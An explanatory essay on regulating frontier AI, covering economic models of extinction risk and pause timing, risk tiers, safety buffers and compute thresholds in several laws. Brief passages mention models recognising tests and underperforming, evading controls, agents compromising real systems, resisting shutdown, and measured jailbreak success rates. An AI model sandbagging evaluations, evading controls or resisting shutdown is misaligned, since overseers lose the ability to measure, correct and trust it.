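Whether we learn more from laboratory tests or from real-world use depends on the harm. A laboratory can measure whether a model gives useful instructions for growing a virus, but it will struggle to show what a chatbot does to schoolchildren's motivation over several years, because that depends on how pupils, teachers and parents respond. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) deals mainly with harms of the second kind, such as lost jobs and misinformation, and favours small-scale experiments over a pause. The argument is persuasive for those harms, but it would be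 reckless to extend it to pandemics, where one bad experiment might cause the full harm.

A more recent model by two other MIT economists, Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), includes both kinds. In it, a company can scale up a technology but cannot scale it back down. The company may know more than the regulator and may care less about harm to others. The regulator's best protection against the worst case is a cap on scale that moves as evidence arrives, set where the regulator would stop if it ran the technology itself. A company with private bad news can always go slower than the cap allows. Restraint today has option value because it keeps the technology small in case bad news arrives later. The proof assumes that the regulator can measure scale and enforce the cap.

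Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, arrive at a similar policy from a different argument. In their model, taxing AI for its expected harm fails because regulators cannot observe what developers believe about the risks. They propose instead that a regulator choose between immediate release and a supervised trial, then use the results of any trial to decide whether to release or withdraw the algorithm.

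### How much risk of extinction could be worth taking

Unlike these models, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) examines what chance of human extinction the benefits of AI could justify. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, that each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone, and that society must decide how many years to use it.

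It should continue until

v(c) = g/h

where g is the growth rate, h is the yearly chance of extinction, and v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and consumption is about $40,000 a person, so v(c) is about 6. With growth of 10% and a risk of 1%, g/h is 10, and society should run the AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their consumption. With a risk of 2%, g/h is 5. Life is already worth more than that, so society should switch the AI off at once.

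How long it takes to get from 6 to 10 depends on how quickly extra money loses its appeal. If it does so slowly (logarithmic utility), society should run the AI for 40 years, which raises consumption 55-fold and carries a one-in-three chance that everyone dies. If the appeal fades a little faster, with a standard measure of risk aversion at 2 instead of 1, society should run the AI for only four and a half years, which raises consumption by 57% and carries a 4% chance of extinction. Jones describes the yearly risks as "completely made up", and the exercise is meant to show how sharply the answer changes with risk aversion.

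In a second version, society faces the extinction risk only once, when it adopts the AI. At a risk aversion of 2, growth of 10% justifies a risk of up to 4.9%. Even infinite consumption justifies only 7.1%, because money can improve a life only so much. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk at 10% growth rises to 29%, because the years of life gained from lower mortality can directly offset those lost to extinction.

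In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares creating AI far more capable than people to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and his argument rests on the possibility that such an AI might cure most of what kills them. He counts only the interests of people already alive, which philosophers call a person-affecting view.

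The simplest calculation assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it. The 1,400 figure is their life expectancy if everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone, a launch raises life expectancy whenever (1 - x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%.

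A launch need not happen immediately, though, and safety research may reduce the risk in the meantime. The best delay is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ - m₁)]

where p is the risk today, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. In plain terms, people should wait as long as another month of safety work removes more risk than another month of ordinary mortality adds. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these delays, among others:

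| Yearly cut in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

With a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the calculated best delay is eight months, after which the launch would still have nearly a 19% chance of killing everyone. Discounting the value of future years at a rate of 3% lengthens that delay to 2.6 years.

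Bostrom also considers when a pause would do the most good. Safety may improve fastest in the first months after a sufficiently capable system exists, because researchers can then study it directly. In many versions of his model, the best course is therefore to develop quickly, then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. Amodei's claim that extra time is more useful now than in 2023 follows similar logic. Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could backfire, for instance by moving the work to less careful developers, and he draws no policy recommendation from the models.

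The most obvious objection is that the calculation gives no weight to the future generations that extinction would prevent from existing. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic predicted that people would quote the paper in favour of acceleration even though it assumes away most of the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, only that it may be part of a more plausible position.

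### Why the models disagree

| Model | How people learn about the danger | What delay costs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Time passes without a disaster | Extra output | Slow adoption when damage is large |
| Gans | They use AI and see what happens | Output and knowledge | Faster adoption if people can reverse it, mixed advice if not |
| Jones | They already know the risk | Growth and perhaps longer lives | Little risk for income, much more for longer lives |
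| Bostrom | Safety work lowers a known risk, and in one version tests reveal it | The deaths of people now alive | Short delays in most cases, ideally late ones |

The gap between Jones and Bostrom is narrower than it looks, because most of Bostrom's 97% figure comes from assuming a 1,400-year life. If superintelligence gave people 60 more years instead of the 40 they would otherwise have, his limit would fall to 33%, close to the 29% that Jones finds when AI halves the death rate. Readers who doubt that AI will radically extend life can reject the 97% figure and still accept the rest of Bostrom's reasoning.

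Even when future generations are given more weight, the acceptable risk depends heavily on whether AI also lowers mortality. If AI brings infinite consumption but no extra years of life, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk in Jones's calculation from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91%, because the calculation counts all the additional people kept alive by lower mortality as a benefit of AI. Someone who thinks the end of humanity is worse than the sum of the individual deaths will not accept this result, and Jones acknowledges that many people have that instinct.

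Jones's model also leaves out safety research, which might lower the risk enough to make waiting the best choice. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adds the option of pausing to make AI safer. After correcting an error in the code in August 2025, Houlden found that a pause was best under some assumptions.

A regulator's approach should depend on which assumptions fit the system. Software that helps a hospital read scans causes harm roughly in proportion to the number of patients, and the hospital can switch it off, so Gans's model suits it well. An AI model that could help people make biological weapons may cause its greatest harm through a single user, and if its weights are open, nobody can recall it. For such a system, testing is most valuable before anyone outside the laboratory has access.

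### A benefit that delay would postpone

Breast screening is one case where the benefits at stake have been measured. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, the full results of a Swedish trial. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to screening by radiologists working with AI or to the usual practice, in which two radiologists read the scans without it.

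Breast cancer screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. Interim results had also shown that AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%, which matters to health services that are short of radiologists.

The trial did not prove the most important benefit. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance. Finding more cancers also does not establish that fewer women die, since some tumours would never have caused trouble. Still, this evidence is much better than the evidence for most claims about AI's benefits, and a health service that waits several more years for certainty will probably miss some cancers it could have found.

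The trial was a kind of staged deployment. The researchers exposed a limited number of women to the new method, compared them with a control group and could have stopped if the AI had missed tumours. Waiting for the trial produced knowledge, but a further delay would produce none if it arose only because a law aimed at frontier models also covered specialised medical software. This is a reason to draft such laws narrowly.

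### What rules cost companies

Laws on frontier AI are too new for anyone to have measured their costs well, so the best evidence comes from other fields. Gans cites work by Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after inventors faced a possible extension of product liability, so the prospect of liability was enough to discourage them.

Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), is the closest large example from software. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store. They concluded that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and that the arrival of new ones fell by half. Some of the lost apps may have abused people's data, and removing such apps was part of the law's purpose. The fall in new apps is harder to justify this way, because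 nobody can say which good ones never appeared.

The same law also affected competition. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) tracked the outside technology suppliers used by more than 27,000 websites. In the week after enforcement began, websites cut their use of these suppliers by 15% for visitors from the European Union. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, and market concentration rose by 17%, largely to the benefit of Google and Facebook. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely.

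Compliance burdens small firms more than large ones because much of its cost is fixed. An audit that costs $1 million takes 10% of the yearly revenue of a company that earns $10 million, and 0.01% of the revenue of one that earns $10 billion. This supports the complaint that heavy AI rules would entrench the leading companies.

It is less clear how far the lesson applies to frontier models. The GDPR applied to nearly everyone who handled personal data, including people who wrote apps in their spare time. A rule for frontier developers would apply to only a handful of companies, and an audit would cost little compared with what they already spend on a single model. The larger burden would probably be delay, if a test holds up a release while rivals go ahead. The evidence from privacy law is therefore a strong argument against broad duties on everyone who builds with AI, but only a weak one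 against narrow duties on the few companies that build the most capable models.

### Faster approval for AI's products

In June 2026, in the essay that proposed binding tests, Amodei argued for stricter rules for frontier models and looser ones for what people make with them. He worries that regulators will miss serious new dangers from AI itself, but also that agencies built for a slower pace of invention will delay good products made with it.

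Drug approval is his main example. A drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the regulatory process in the United States or Europe, partly because regulators reasonably assume that most candidates do not work and many are unsafe. AI could greatly increase the number of candidates. Suppose an agency can assess 100 a year and applications rise to 150. The backlog would grow by 50 a year, and after four years a new applicant would wait two years before assessment began. Better drugs would then reach patients later than they do now.

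Amodei wants agencies to keep testing but to decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept AI methods in place of slow or expensive steps. For example, sufficiently accurate toxicity predictions might replace some animal studies, and simulated control groups might reduce the number of patients a trial must recruit. This would be a staged control, because agencies could switch as soon as the methods met that standard.

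He also wants more use of surrogate endpoints, which are early measurements that stand in for what patients care about, such as a change in the blood in place of longer life. Surrogates that track the real outcome can save years, but caution is warranted because a treatment can improve a surrogate and still kill patients. In 1989 a large American trial found that two drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats also made heart patients more likely to die. Even with AI, researchers still need to check that a surrogate tracks the real outcome.

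Anthropic has an interest in this proposal too, since faster approval would make AI more valuable to drug companies. But the two halves of Amodei's position are still consistent. Clinical trials meet both conditions for useful staging, because the harm from a bad drug grows with the number of people who take it and early patients reveal a good deal about later ones. Regulators can also withdraw a drug, whereas a frontier model with dangerous biological knowledge may meet neither condition and may be impossible to withdraw. Faster drug approval could even reduce the danger from such models, because new vaccines and treatments would reach patients sooner if someone engineered a disease.

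## What a risk tier is and how one is set

A regulator who wants light rules for software that reads hospital scans, and strict ones for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, needs a way to sort AI systems. Risk tiers can do this if each one has three parts:

- a boundary, such as "the model can significantly help a novice make a biological weapon"
- a way to measure which side of the boundary a system is on, such as a trial in which some novices work with the model and others have only an internet search
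- duties fixed in advance, such as blocking dangerous requests and protecting the model from theft

A risk tier needs a measurement that determines which models belong in it, or developers and regulators will argue about where to place every new model. The tier's duties should also be fixed in advance. Otherwise, a company that finds its model over the boundary must decide what to do just before a planned release, when it has the most reason to do little.

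### Four ways to sort the same system

A tier can depend on a system's use, its capabilities, the harm it is expected to do, or its residual risk, which is the risk left after safeguards are in place. The EU AI Act relies heavily on use, and most company safety frameworks rely on capability. Some laws use training compute or a developer's revenue as a rough substitute because these are easier to measure.

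Suppose a hotel chain uses a frontier model to answer questions about bookings, and the model also knows enough virology to help someone make a weapon. Without safeguards, the hotel's chatbot has a 0.1% chance each year of contributing to an attack that kills 1,000 people, which comes to one expected death. Filters would stop nine in ten such attacks. If there are four tiers, from 1 (lightest) to 4 (strictest), with invented boundaries at 0.01, 0.5 and 10 expected deaths a year, the chatbot could land in any of them:

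| Basis of the tier | What counts | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| Use | It answers questions about bookings | 1 |
| Capability | It could help make a biological weapon | 4 |
| Expected harm | One expected death a year without safeguards | 3 |
| Residual risk | 0.1 expected deaths a year with filters | 2 |

Each basis suits a different duty. Use is a good guide to what the hotel should do, such as telling guests that they are talking to a machine. The developer's duty to guard the model's weights should depend on capability, because a thief could remove the filters and use the model for other purposes. Residual risk suits the decision to release a model, because it gives developers credit for good safeguards and so a reason to improve them.

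Setting a tier by residual risk requires measuring how well the safeguards work. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI security vendor Gray Swan, reports how often attackers seeking help with chemical weapons get past a model's safeguards in one attempt. In November 2026 the figure was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. If every attempt were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 50 attempts on Astra, or 12 on Neon. Real attackers learn from their failures, though a provider may notice and ban them. Getting past the safeguards also doesn't by itself give an attacker a weapon, so estimating residual risk requires more than these rates.

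### From a hazard to a tier

In June 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published *Risk Tiers*, a memo on how to set tiers for advanced AI, after a meeting of experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) observed that companies were using different and sometimes incompatible methods, which made it hard to work out the total risk society was accepting from them.

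The process starts with a risk model, which traces how a property of an AI system could lead to harm. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) divide this work into building scenarios and estimating how likely and severe each one is. They stress that a capability score is an input to a risk model, not its result. In a biological attack scenario, for example, someone must want to carry out the attack, get past the model's filters, receive help that makes a real difference, obtain materials, and make and release the agent. The probability of the attack is the product of each step's probability, given the steps before it.

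Touzet and colleagues warn that published estimates tend to overlook how the steps of an attack are correlated. Suppose 10% of would-be attackers are skilled. A skilled attacker has a 50% chance of getting past the filters and then a 20% chance of making the weapon, and the others have no chance at either. Multiplying the average chances across all attackers, 5% and 2%, gives 0.1%. The correct answer is 1% (10% × 50% × 20%), ten times higher, because the people who get past the filters are also the ones who can make the weapon.

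No single organisation has all the numbers needed to set a risk tier. A developer knows its model best, but Caputo and colleagues suggest that governments are better placed to judge what malicious groups can do.

Risk managers then place each harm on a grid of likelihood and severity, as the nuclear and aviation industries do. In the memo's example, an 85% chance of a fairly insignificant harm and a 1% chance of a serious one might both be acceptable, but raising those chances to 95% and 5% might make both unacceptable. Caputo and colleagues think this method suits cybersecurity best, because organisations already report many attacks, and smaller attacks on weak systems will probably come before larger ones.

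For some dangers, numerical estimates would be close to guesswork. The outcomes of a loss of control vary so much that nobody can put a useful figure on its severity, and damage to fundamental rights may never fit on a numerical scale. For such dangers, the memo recommends choosing representative scenarios, with the full scenario defining the top tier and partial versions defining lower ones. For loss of control, a low tier might cover a model that evades a control during a test. A higher one might cover agents that compromise real systems but that their operator can still stop, as happened at OpenAI in July 2026. The top tier would cover agents that nobody can stop. Such a scale is easy to understand, but it works only if the duties at each tier are strong enough to prevent the next, since a rule that takes effect only after the top tier is reached is useless. Where even scenarios are impractical,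 the memo recommends tiers based on capability.

All these estimates contain errors, so Caputo and colleagues add safety buffers, margins that keep borderline systems from being placed in too low a tier. If a tier begins at 10 expected deaths and estimates may be too low by a factor of three, a regulator could apply that tier's duties to systems with an estimate of about 3.3 or more. The buffers should be larger where measurement is worse and in the higher tiers, where a mistake would do more harm.

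### Classifying a model more than once

A developer can forecast roughly what a model will be able to do from its planned computing power, data and design. Under the memo's proposal, this forecast would determine a preliminary tier before pre-training begins. Some duties have to start then, because a company that secures its weights only after training has left them exposed for months. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) also favours doing the risk work before the final training run, mainly because the work is less burdensome then.

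The developer then tests the model at checkpoints during pre-training, at the end of pre-training, and after post-training, when many of the safeguards are in place. A result above the forecast can move the model to a higher tier. Assessment continues after release because the risk can rise even if the model hasn't changed. Someone may discover a new way around the filters, or a skilled and dangerous group may emerge. New tools can also make an old model more capable. Retesting every old model after each advance would be expensive, so the memo suggests grouping models trained with similar amounts of computing and data, and testing one from each group. Nobody has yet established whether similar models respond to new tools in similar ways.

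When a model's risk tier is too high, regulators can either set a risk budget and let the developer choose any combination of safeguards that brings the model under it, or require particular safeguards whatever the cost. Under the first approach, a developer might pay $500,000 for a filter that makes it 10% harder to extract dangerous help (the memo's figures are arbitrary), or find something cheaper that works as well. A risk budget encourages invention, but it depends on knowing how much each safeguard reduces risk, and that science is immature. Fixed requirements therefore make more sense for protections with an obvious purpose, such as securing weights. If attackers can remove every available safeguard, an extremely capable model may belong in the unacceptable tier no matter what its developer adds.

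Caputo and colleagues accept that a model's benefits could sometimes justify releasing it despite a high tier. For now, though, they would base tiers on harm alone, because nobody can say how likely a particular model is to help cure cancer, or how to compare economic growth with lives lost in a terrorist attack. Leaving benefits out is reasonable when classifying an individual model, but tiers based only on harm cannot be proportionate unless whoever draws the boundaries considers benefits. Evidence such as the Swedish breast screening trial makes this possible for specialised medical software, but there is much less evidence for frontier models.

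### Three risks with the same expected deaths

A tier based on expected harm treats a likely small disaster and an unlikely huge one alike if their averages match. Consider three models, each of which poses one risk:

| Chance of disaster | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths | Disaster-free releases needed to rule out a higher chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 2 | 14 |
| 0.2% | 1,000 | 2 | About 1,500 |
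| 0.0002% | 1,000,000 | 2 | About 1.5 million |

There is a good argument for putting all three in one tier. Each death matters equally, and a regulator who spends more to prevent a death in a large disaster than one in a small disaster will save fewer people overall.

The three estimates are not equally reliable. The last column gives the number of independent, comparable releases that would have to pass without a disaster to show with 95% confidence that the chance of one is no higher than stated. Developers could make 14 such releases in a year or two but will never make 1.5 million, so the smallest probability has to come from a risk model, which may be wrong.

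Suppose there is a 1% chance that it is wrong and that the true chance of the million-death disaster is 0.1%. The overall chance is then

99% × 0.0002% + 1% × 0.1% ≈ 0.0012%

which means about 12 expected deaths instead of 2. Ten of the 12 come from the possibility of a mistake. The ten-death risk hardly changes under the same doubt. Even if a mistake there meant that disaster was certain, the expected deaths would rise only from 2 to 2.08. If a stricter tier begins at 10 expected deaths, the million-death risk belongs in it and the ten-death risk does not, although both began with the same average.

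This conclusion does not depend on a special aversion to large disasters. Another reason to separate the two is that a disaster that kills a million people might also overwhelm hospitals and governments, causing further deaths that the estimate left out.

Critics can fairly reply that this reasoning would put any model in the top tier, since anyone can imagine a 1% chance of some dreadful mistake. A regulator should therefore require a step-by-step account of how the model could lead to the harm, and a justification for the probability assigned to it. This will exclude the wilder scenarios, but it won't produce a precise probability for the rest.

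Touzet and colleagues looked at nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine estimates of probability with firm guarantees against events they consider unacceptable. Such a guarantee comes from designing a system so that the event cannot happen under stated conditions. AI developers can't yet offer much of this, because their models' internal workings come from training and nobody specifies them by hand. Until they can, a grid with a separate limit for each level of severity is better than one limit on expected deaths.

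### What biology and nuclear safety can lend

Laboratories and nuclear sites have used tiers for decades. American laboratories use four biosafety levels. At level 1, students can handle harmless microbes on an open bench. At level 4, which covers viruses such as Ebola, researchers work in sealed cabinets or in full-body suits with their own air supply. The US Department of Energy sorts its nuclear facilities into three hazard categories, according to whether an accident could do significant harm beyond the site, within it, or only close to the source. The category depends mainly on how much radioactive material a facility holds, and the facility's safeguards have little effect on it.

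*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned American proposal from November, would do the same for AI. NIST, the US standards institute, would work with the Energy Department's laboratories and with defence, intelligence and health agencies to define common hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test them against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners inside the leading companies would check that safeguards matched each model's level.

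The proposal's best feature is that companies with equally dangerous models would face the same requirements, which they do not when each company writes its own levels. Federal agencies also know more than AI companies do about weapons and the people who want them.

AI models are harder to measure than nuclear material, which weakens the comparison. An inspector can weigh plutonium, and better software won't increase the amount, but an AI model can become more capable after release when users connect it to new tools. A laboratory also usually knows which viruses it holds, while a developer has to test its model to find out what it can do. And a laboratory's biosafety level protects people from something that is supposed to stay inside the building, but companies build AI models to give millions of people access to them.

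Biosafety is the more useful comparison, because a laboratory's containment level depends partly on the work done there. The same virus may require stricter containment when researchers grow it in large volumes. An AI scale could likewise assign one level to a model behind a company's filters and a higher one to the same model with open weights. Testing the scale against real incidents would help most with cyberattacks, which are common, and least with AI-assisted pandemics, which have never happened. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* doesn't say how many levels there should be or where the boundaries should go, so the agencies would have six months to decide both, which is the hardest part of setting the scale.

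### Counting dangerous properties

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, sets tiers in *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) by counting how many of three properties a system has to a high degree. The properties are autonomy (carrying out many-step tasks without much human oversight), generality (having a wide range of uses, including some that the developer did not train for), and intelligence (matching human experts at the tasks the system does best). Assigning a tier this way does not involve estimating probabilities, although one of the tiers then requires a numerical limit on risk.

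| Tier | What puts a system there | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None of the properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | One | Nothing | Safety audits by national authorities |
| 2 | Two | Registration | Approval of a numerical limit on the risk of major harm |
| 3 | All three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Mathematical proof that the system is controllable |
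| 4 | More than 10^27 FLOP in training, or 10^20 FLOP per second in use | Prohibited until countries agree to lift the cap | Prohibited until countries agree to lift the cap |

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is in Tier 1 because it outperforms every human at one narrow task. OpenAI's GPT-3 is also in Tier 1 because it is general but not very competent. OpenAI's later model o3 is in Tier 2 because it is both general and intelligent.

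Counting properties is quick and focuses on the combination that makes loss of control most plausible, but it handles misuse badly. A system that was superb at designing viruses and could do nothing else would have one property, so it would share a tier with GPT-3 and its developer could train it without telling anyone. The properties are also matters of degree. The agents of 2026 carry out long tasks with little supervision, and a strict reader would put the best of them in Tier 3. Tier 3 would in practice be a ban, because nobody can yet prove mathematically that a large neural network will never resist being turned off. The institute expects AI itself to help write programs that people can verify, and argues that narrower tools could deliver almost all of AI's benefits in the meantime. A reader who doubts either claim will think Tier 3 gives up a great deal.

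### When a test misses a capability

Most tiers for frontier models depend on capability tests, which show only the minimum a model can do. A model that fails a dangerous task may lack the ability, but the testers may also have given it poor instructions or too few tools, or the model may have recognised the test and underperformed. Models also have uneven abilities, so one that does badly on ten virology tasks may do well on an eleventh that nobody tried.

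Safety buffers and repeated tests reduce this problem. Regulators can also move a model up a tier when a test shows it has a dangerous ability, but move it down only if skilled testers have made a serious effort to bring out the ability and failed. This will keep some harmless models in a tier that is too high, and their users will lose some of the benefit. That loss seems acceptable near the top of the scale, but not near the bottom, where a mistake is easier to correct.

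### Who chooses the acceptable level

Risk estimates also contain value judgements. A regulator who wants to give large disasters extra weight could raise the number of deaths to the power of 1.2 before multiplying by the probability. The three risks that each had two expected deaths would then score about 3, 8 and 32. No experiment can show whether 1.2 is the right power, or whether the scale should also count lost rights and wrecked businesses.

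This objection is correct, but it applies equally to decisions made without tiers. A company that releases a model has accepted some level of risk on other people's behalf, whether or not it has written the level down. Caputo and colleagues value tiers partly because they make people decide openly how much risk is too much.

At present, AI companies mostly set the risk tiers themselves. They have the expertise, but caution costs them sales. Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (October 2026) reported on a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. Under the bill, the US government could block a model only if it put at least 50 people at risk of imminent serious harm or death, or threatened $1 billion in property damage. Any threshold counted in lives will look callous in a headline, and a law without one would still tolerate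 some risk. But Anthropic would be subject to the rule it was proposing, and the number it chose matters. A model with a 20% chance of killing ten people would not meet the 50-person test, however certain the estimate.

Caputo and colleagues argue that governments should answer this question after public debate, and suggest surveying the people who would bear the risk. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations asked the Senate to let government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards. Governments have hardly begun this work. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps, the first of which is the need to define the harms and the acceptable risks. Officials also know less about the models than developers do, and industry may capture them.

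Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, large developers would write their own thresholds for catastrophic risk, subject to minimum requirements and a yearly independent audit, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026). This uses the companies' knowledge, but it sets an acceptable level of risk only if the minimum requirements are specific. If they only require each developer to have a threshold, one company could choose 50 deaths and another 5,000, and an auditor could find that both had complied.

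## Which developers and models the strictest rules cover

Regulators have to choose which models to test before they can assign them to tiers. Thorough testing for biological or cyber risks needs scarce specialists, and most AI systems don't warrant it. In September 2023, The Future Society's *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* counted more than 400 providers of generative AI systems, but only about ten providers of cutting-edge general-purpose models. Regulators need a first filter that takes little effort to apply to every model.

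A filter can include harmless models or exclude dangerous ones. Suppose there are 400 models, ten of them dangerous, and a full test costs $2 million (all invented figures). Testing every model would cost $800 million. A strict filter selects 20 models, which cost $40 million to test, but misses one dangerous model. A looser filter selects 60, which cost $120 million to test, and misses none. The looser filter is worth the extra $80 million if testing the tenth dangerous model prevents more than $80 million in expected harm, which is easy to believe of a model that could help start a pandemic.

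But the looser filter also catches 39 more harmless models. The real cost could be far above $80 million if each of them reaches its users three months late, or close to nothing if their developers only have to fill in a form. A low threshold therefore suits a registration requirement, while rules that can delay a release should apply only when there is stronger reason to believe the model is dangerous.

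California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires officials who review its definitions to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple it is to determine whether they are covered, and whether outsiders can check the answer (AGORA's unofficial copy of the statute, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Training compute does well on the first two criteria.

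### Estimating training compute

The usual estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, the short pieces of text from which the model learns. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Some models use only part of their network for each token, and for these N counts only the active parameters.

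A model with 200 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This amount of training compute is above a threshold of 10^25 operations and well below one of 10^26. The same model would have to train on about 83 trillion tokens to reach 10^26.

The formula covers only pre-training. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers and learns from the ones that score well, which takes roughly eight operations per parameter for each token it writes and trains on. Five trillion such tokens would add 8 × 10^24 FLOP and bring the total to 2.6 × 10^25. A model can therefore finish pre-training below a threshold and cross it in post-training.

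Outsiders can rarely do this calculation for a leading model, because developers seldom publish the parameter and token counts. Compute is therefore a weak measure on SB 53's third quality, external verifiability, unless a regulator can demand the records.

### The thresholds in five laws and one proposal

| Rule | Training compute | Further conditions for the strictest duties | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
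| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | None | August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year | January 2026 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10^26 | State-of-the-art technology, and a risk of broad and serious effects on life, physical safety and basic rights | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | As in California | January 2027 |
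| Illinois, SB 315 | More than 10^26 | As in California | January 2027 |
| Anthropic's proposal | More than 10^25 | Over $500 million in yearly revenue from AI, or over $1 billion in yearly AI research spending | Not law |

In the EU, a general-purpose model that crosses the threshold is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer must then meet the AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models. The developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

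The American definitions are nearly identical. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat California's rule that the compute total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In all three states, a company that trains a model above 10^26 FLOP has some duties whatever its size, and has the rest only if its revenue exceeds a threshold. New York exempts academic research by its universities. Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* predicts that the law will reach only a handful of companies.

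New York's law was originally broader in one respect, because it covered some smaller models trained on the output of larger ones. That version covered models above 10^26 operations only if they had cost more than $100 million in computing. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a later amendment replaced the law's compute-spending test for "large" developers with California's revenue test.

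If a threshold is set in dollars of compute, a drop in chip rental prices can move a training run below it. If a chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $139 million. At $1.40 an hour, the same run costs about $97 million and falls below a $100 million threshold, although the model is just as capable.

A model must meet all three of South Korea's conditions to be covered. The Asia Business Daily reports that the government based its compute figure on a US national security memorandum. When the law took effect, officials believed that no model met the conditions, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. A threshold that covers no developers at first can still be useful if it gives them advance notice, but officials have to detect when a model crosses it.

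In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) proposed a federal threshold that combines the EU's compute figure with a test of the developer's size. The differences from the state laws matter most for companies that spend heavily before they earn much. Consider three invented developers, each with a model that took 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP to train:

| Developer | EU | Strictest duties in the three states | Anthropic's proposal |
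|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up with $50 million in revenue and $600 million in research spending | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Laboratory with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in research spending | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Conglomerate with $50 billion in revenue, $600 million of it from AI | Covered | Covered | Covered |

If training the model had used only 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the state laws would cover none of the three, and the other two columns would stay the same.

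The spending test improves on the state laws' revenue test, because a laboratory can build a dangerous model before it sells anything. The state test also uses the previous year's revenue, so a company that opened in January 2027 and earned $3 billion by December would not count as large until January 2028.

The proposal would cover Anthropic, which earns far more than $500 million a year, but its lower compute threshold would also cover competitors with smaller models that the state laws exempt. Covering those competitors would benefit Anthropic, whether or not it is good policy.

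### How compute fails as a proxy

Training compute became a popular criterion because larger training runs had reliably produced more capable models. Developers now have several other ways to improve a model, so training compute is a weaker guide to capability.

Better algorithms and data let a developer reach the same ability with less compute. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens for the base model behind R1, its inexpensive but powerful reasoning model. The formula puts the base model's training compute at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the American one.

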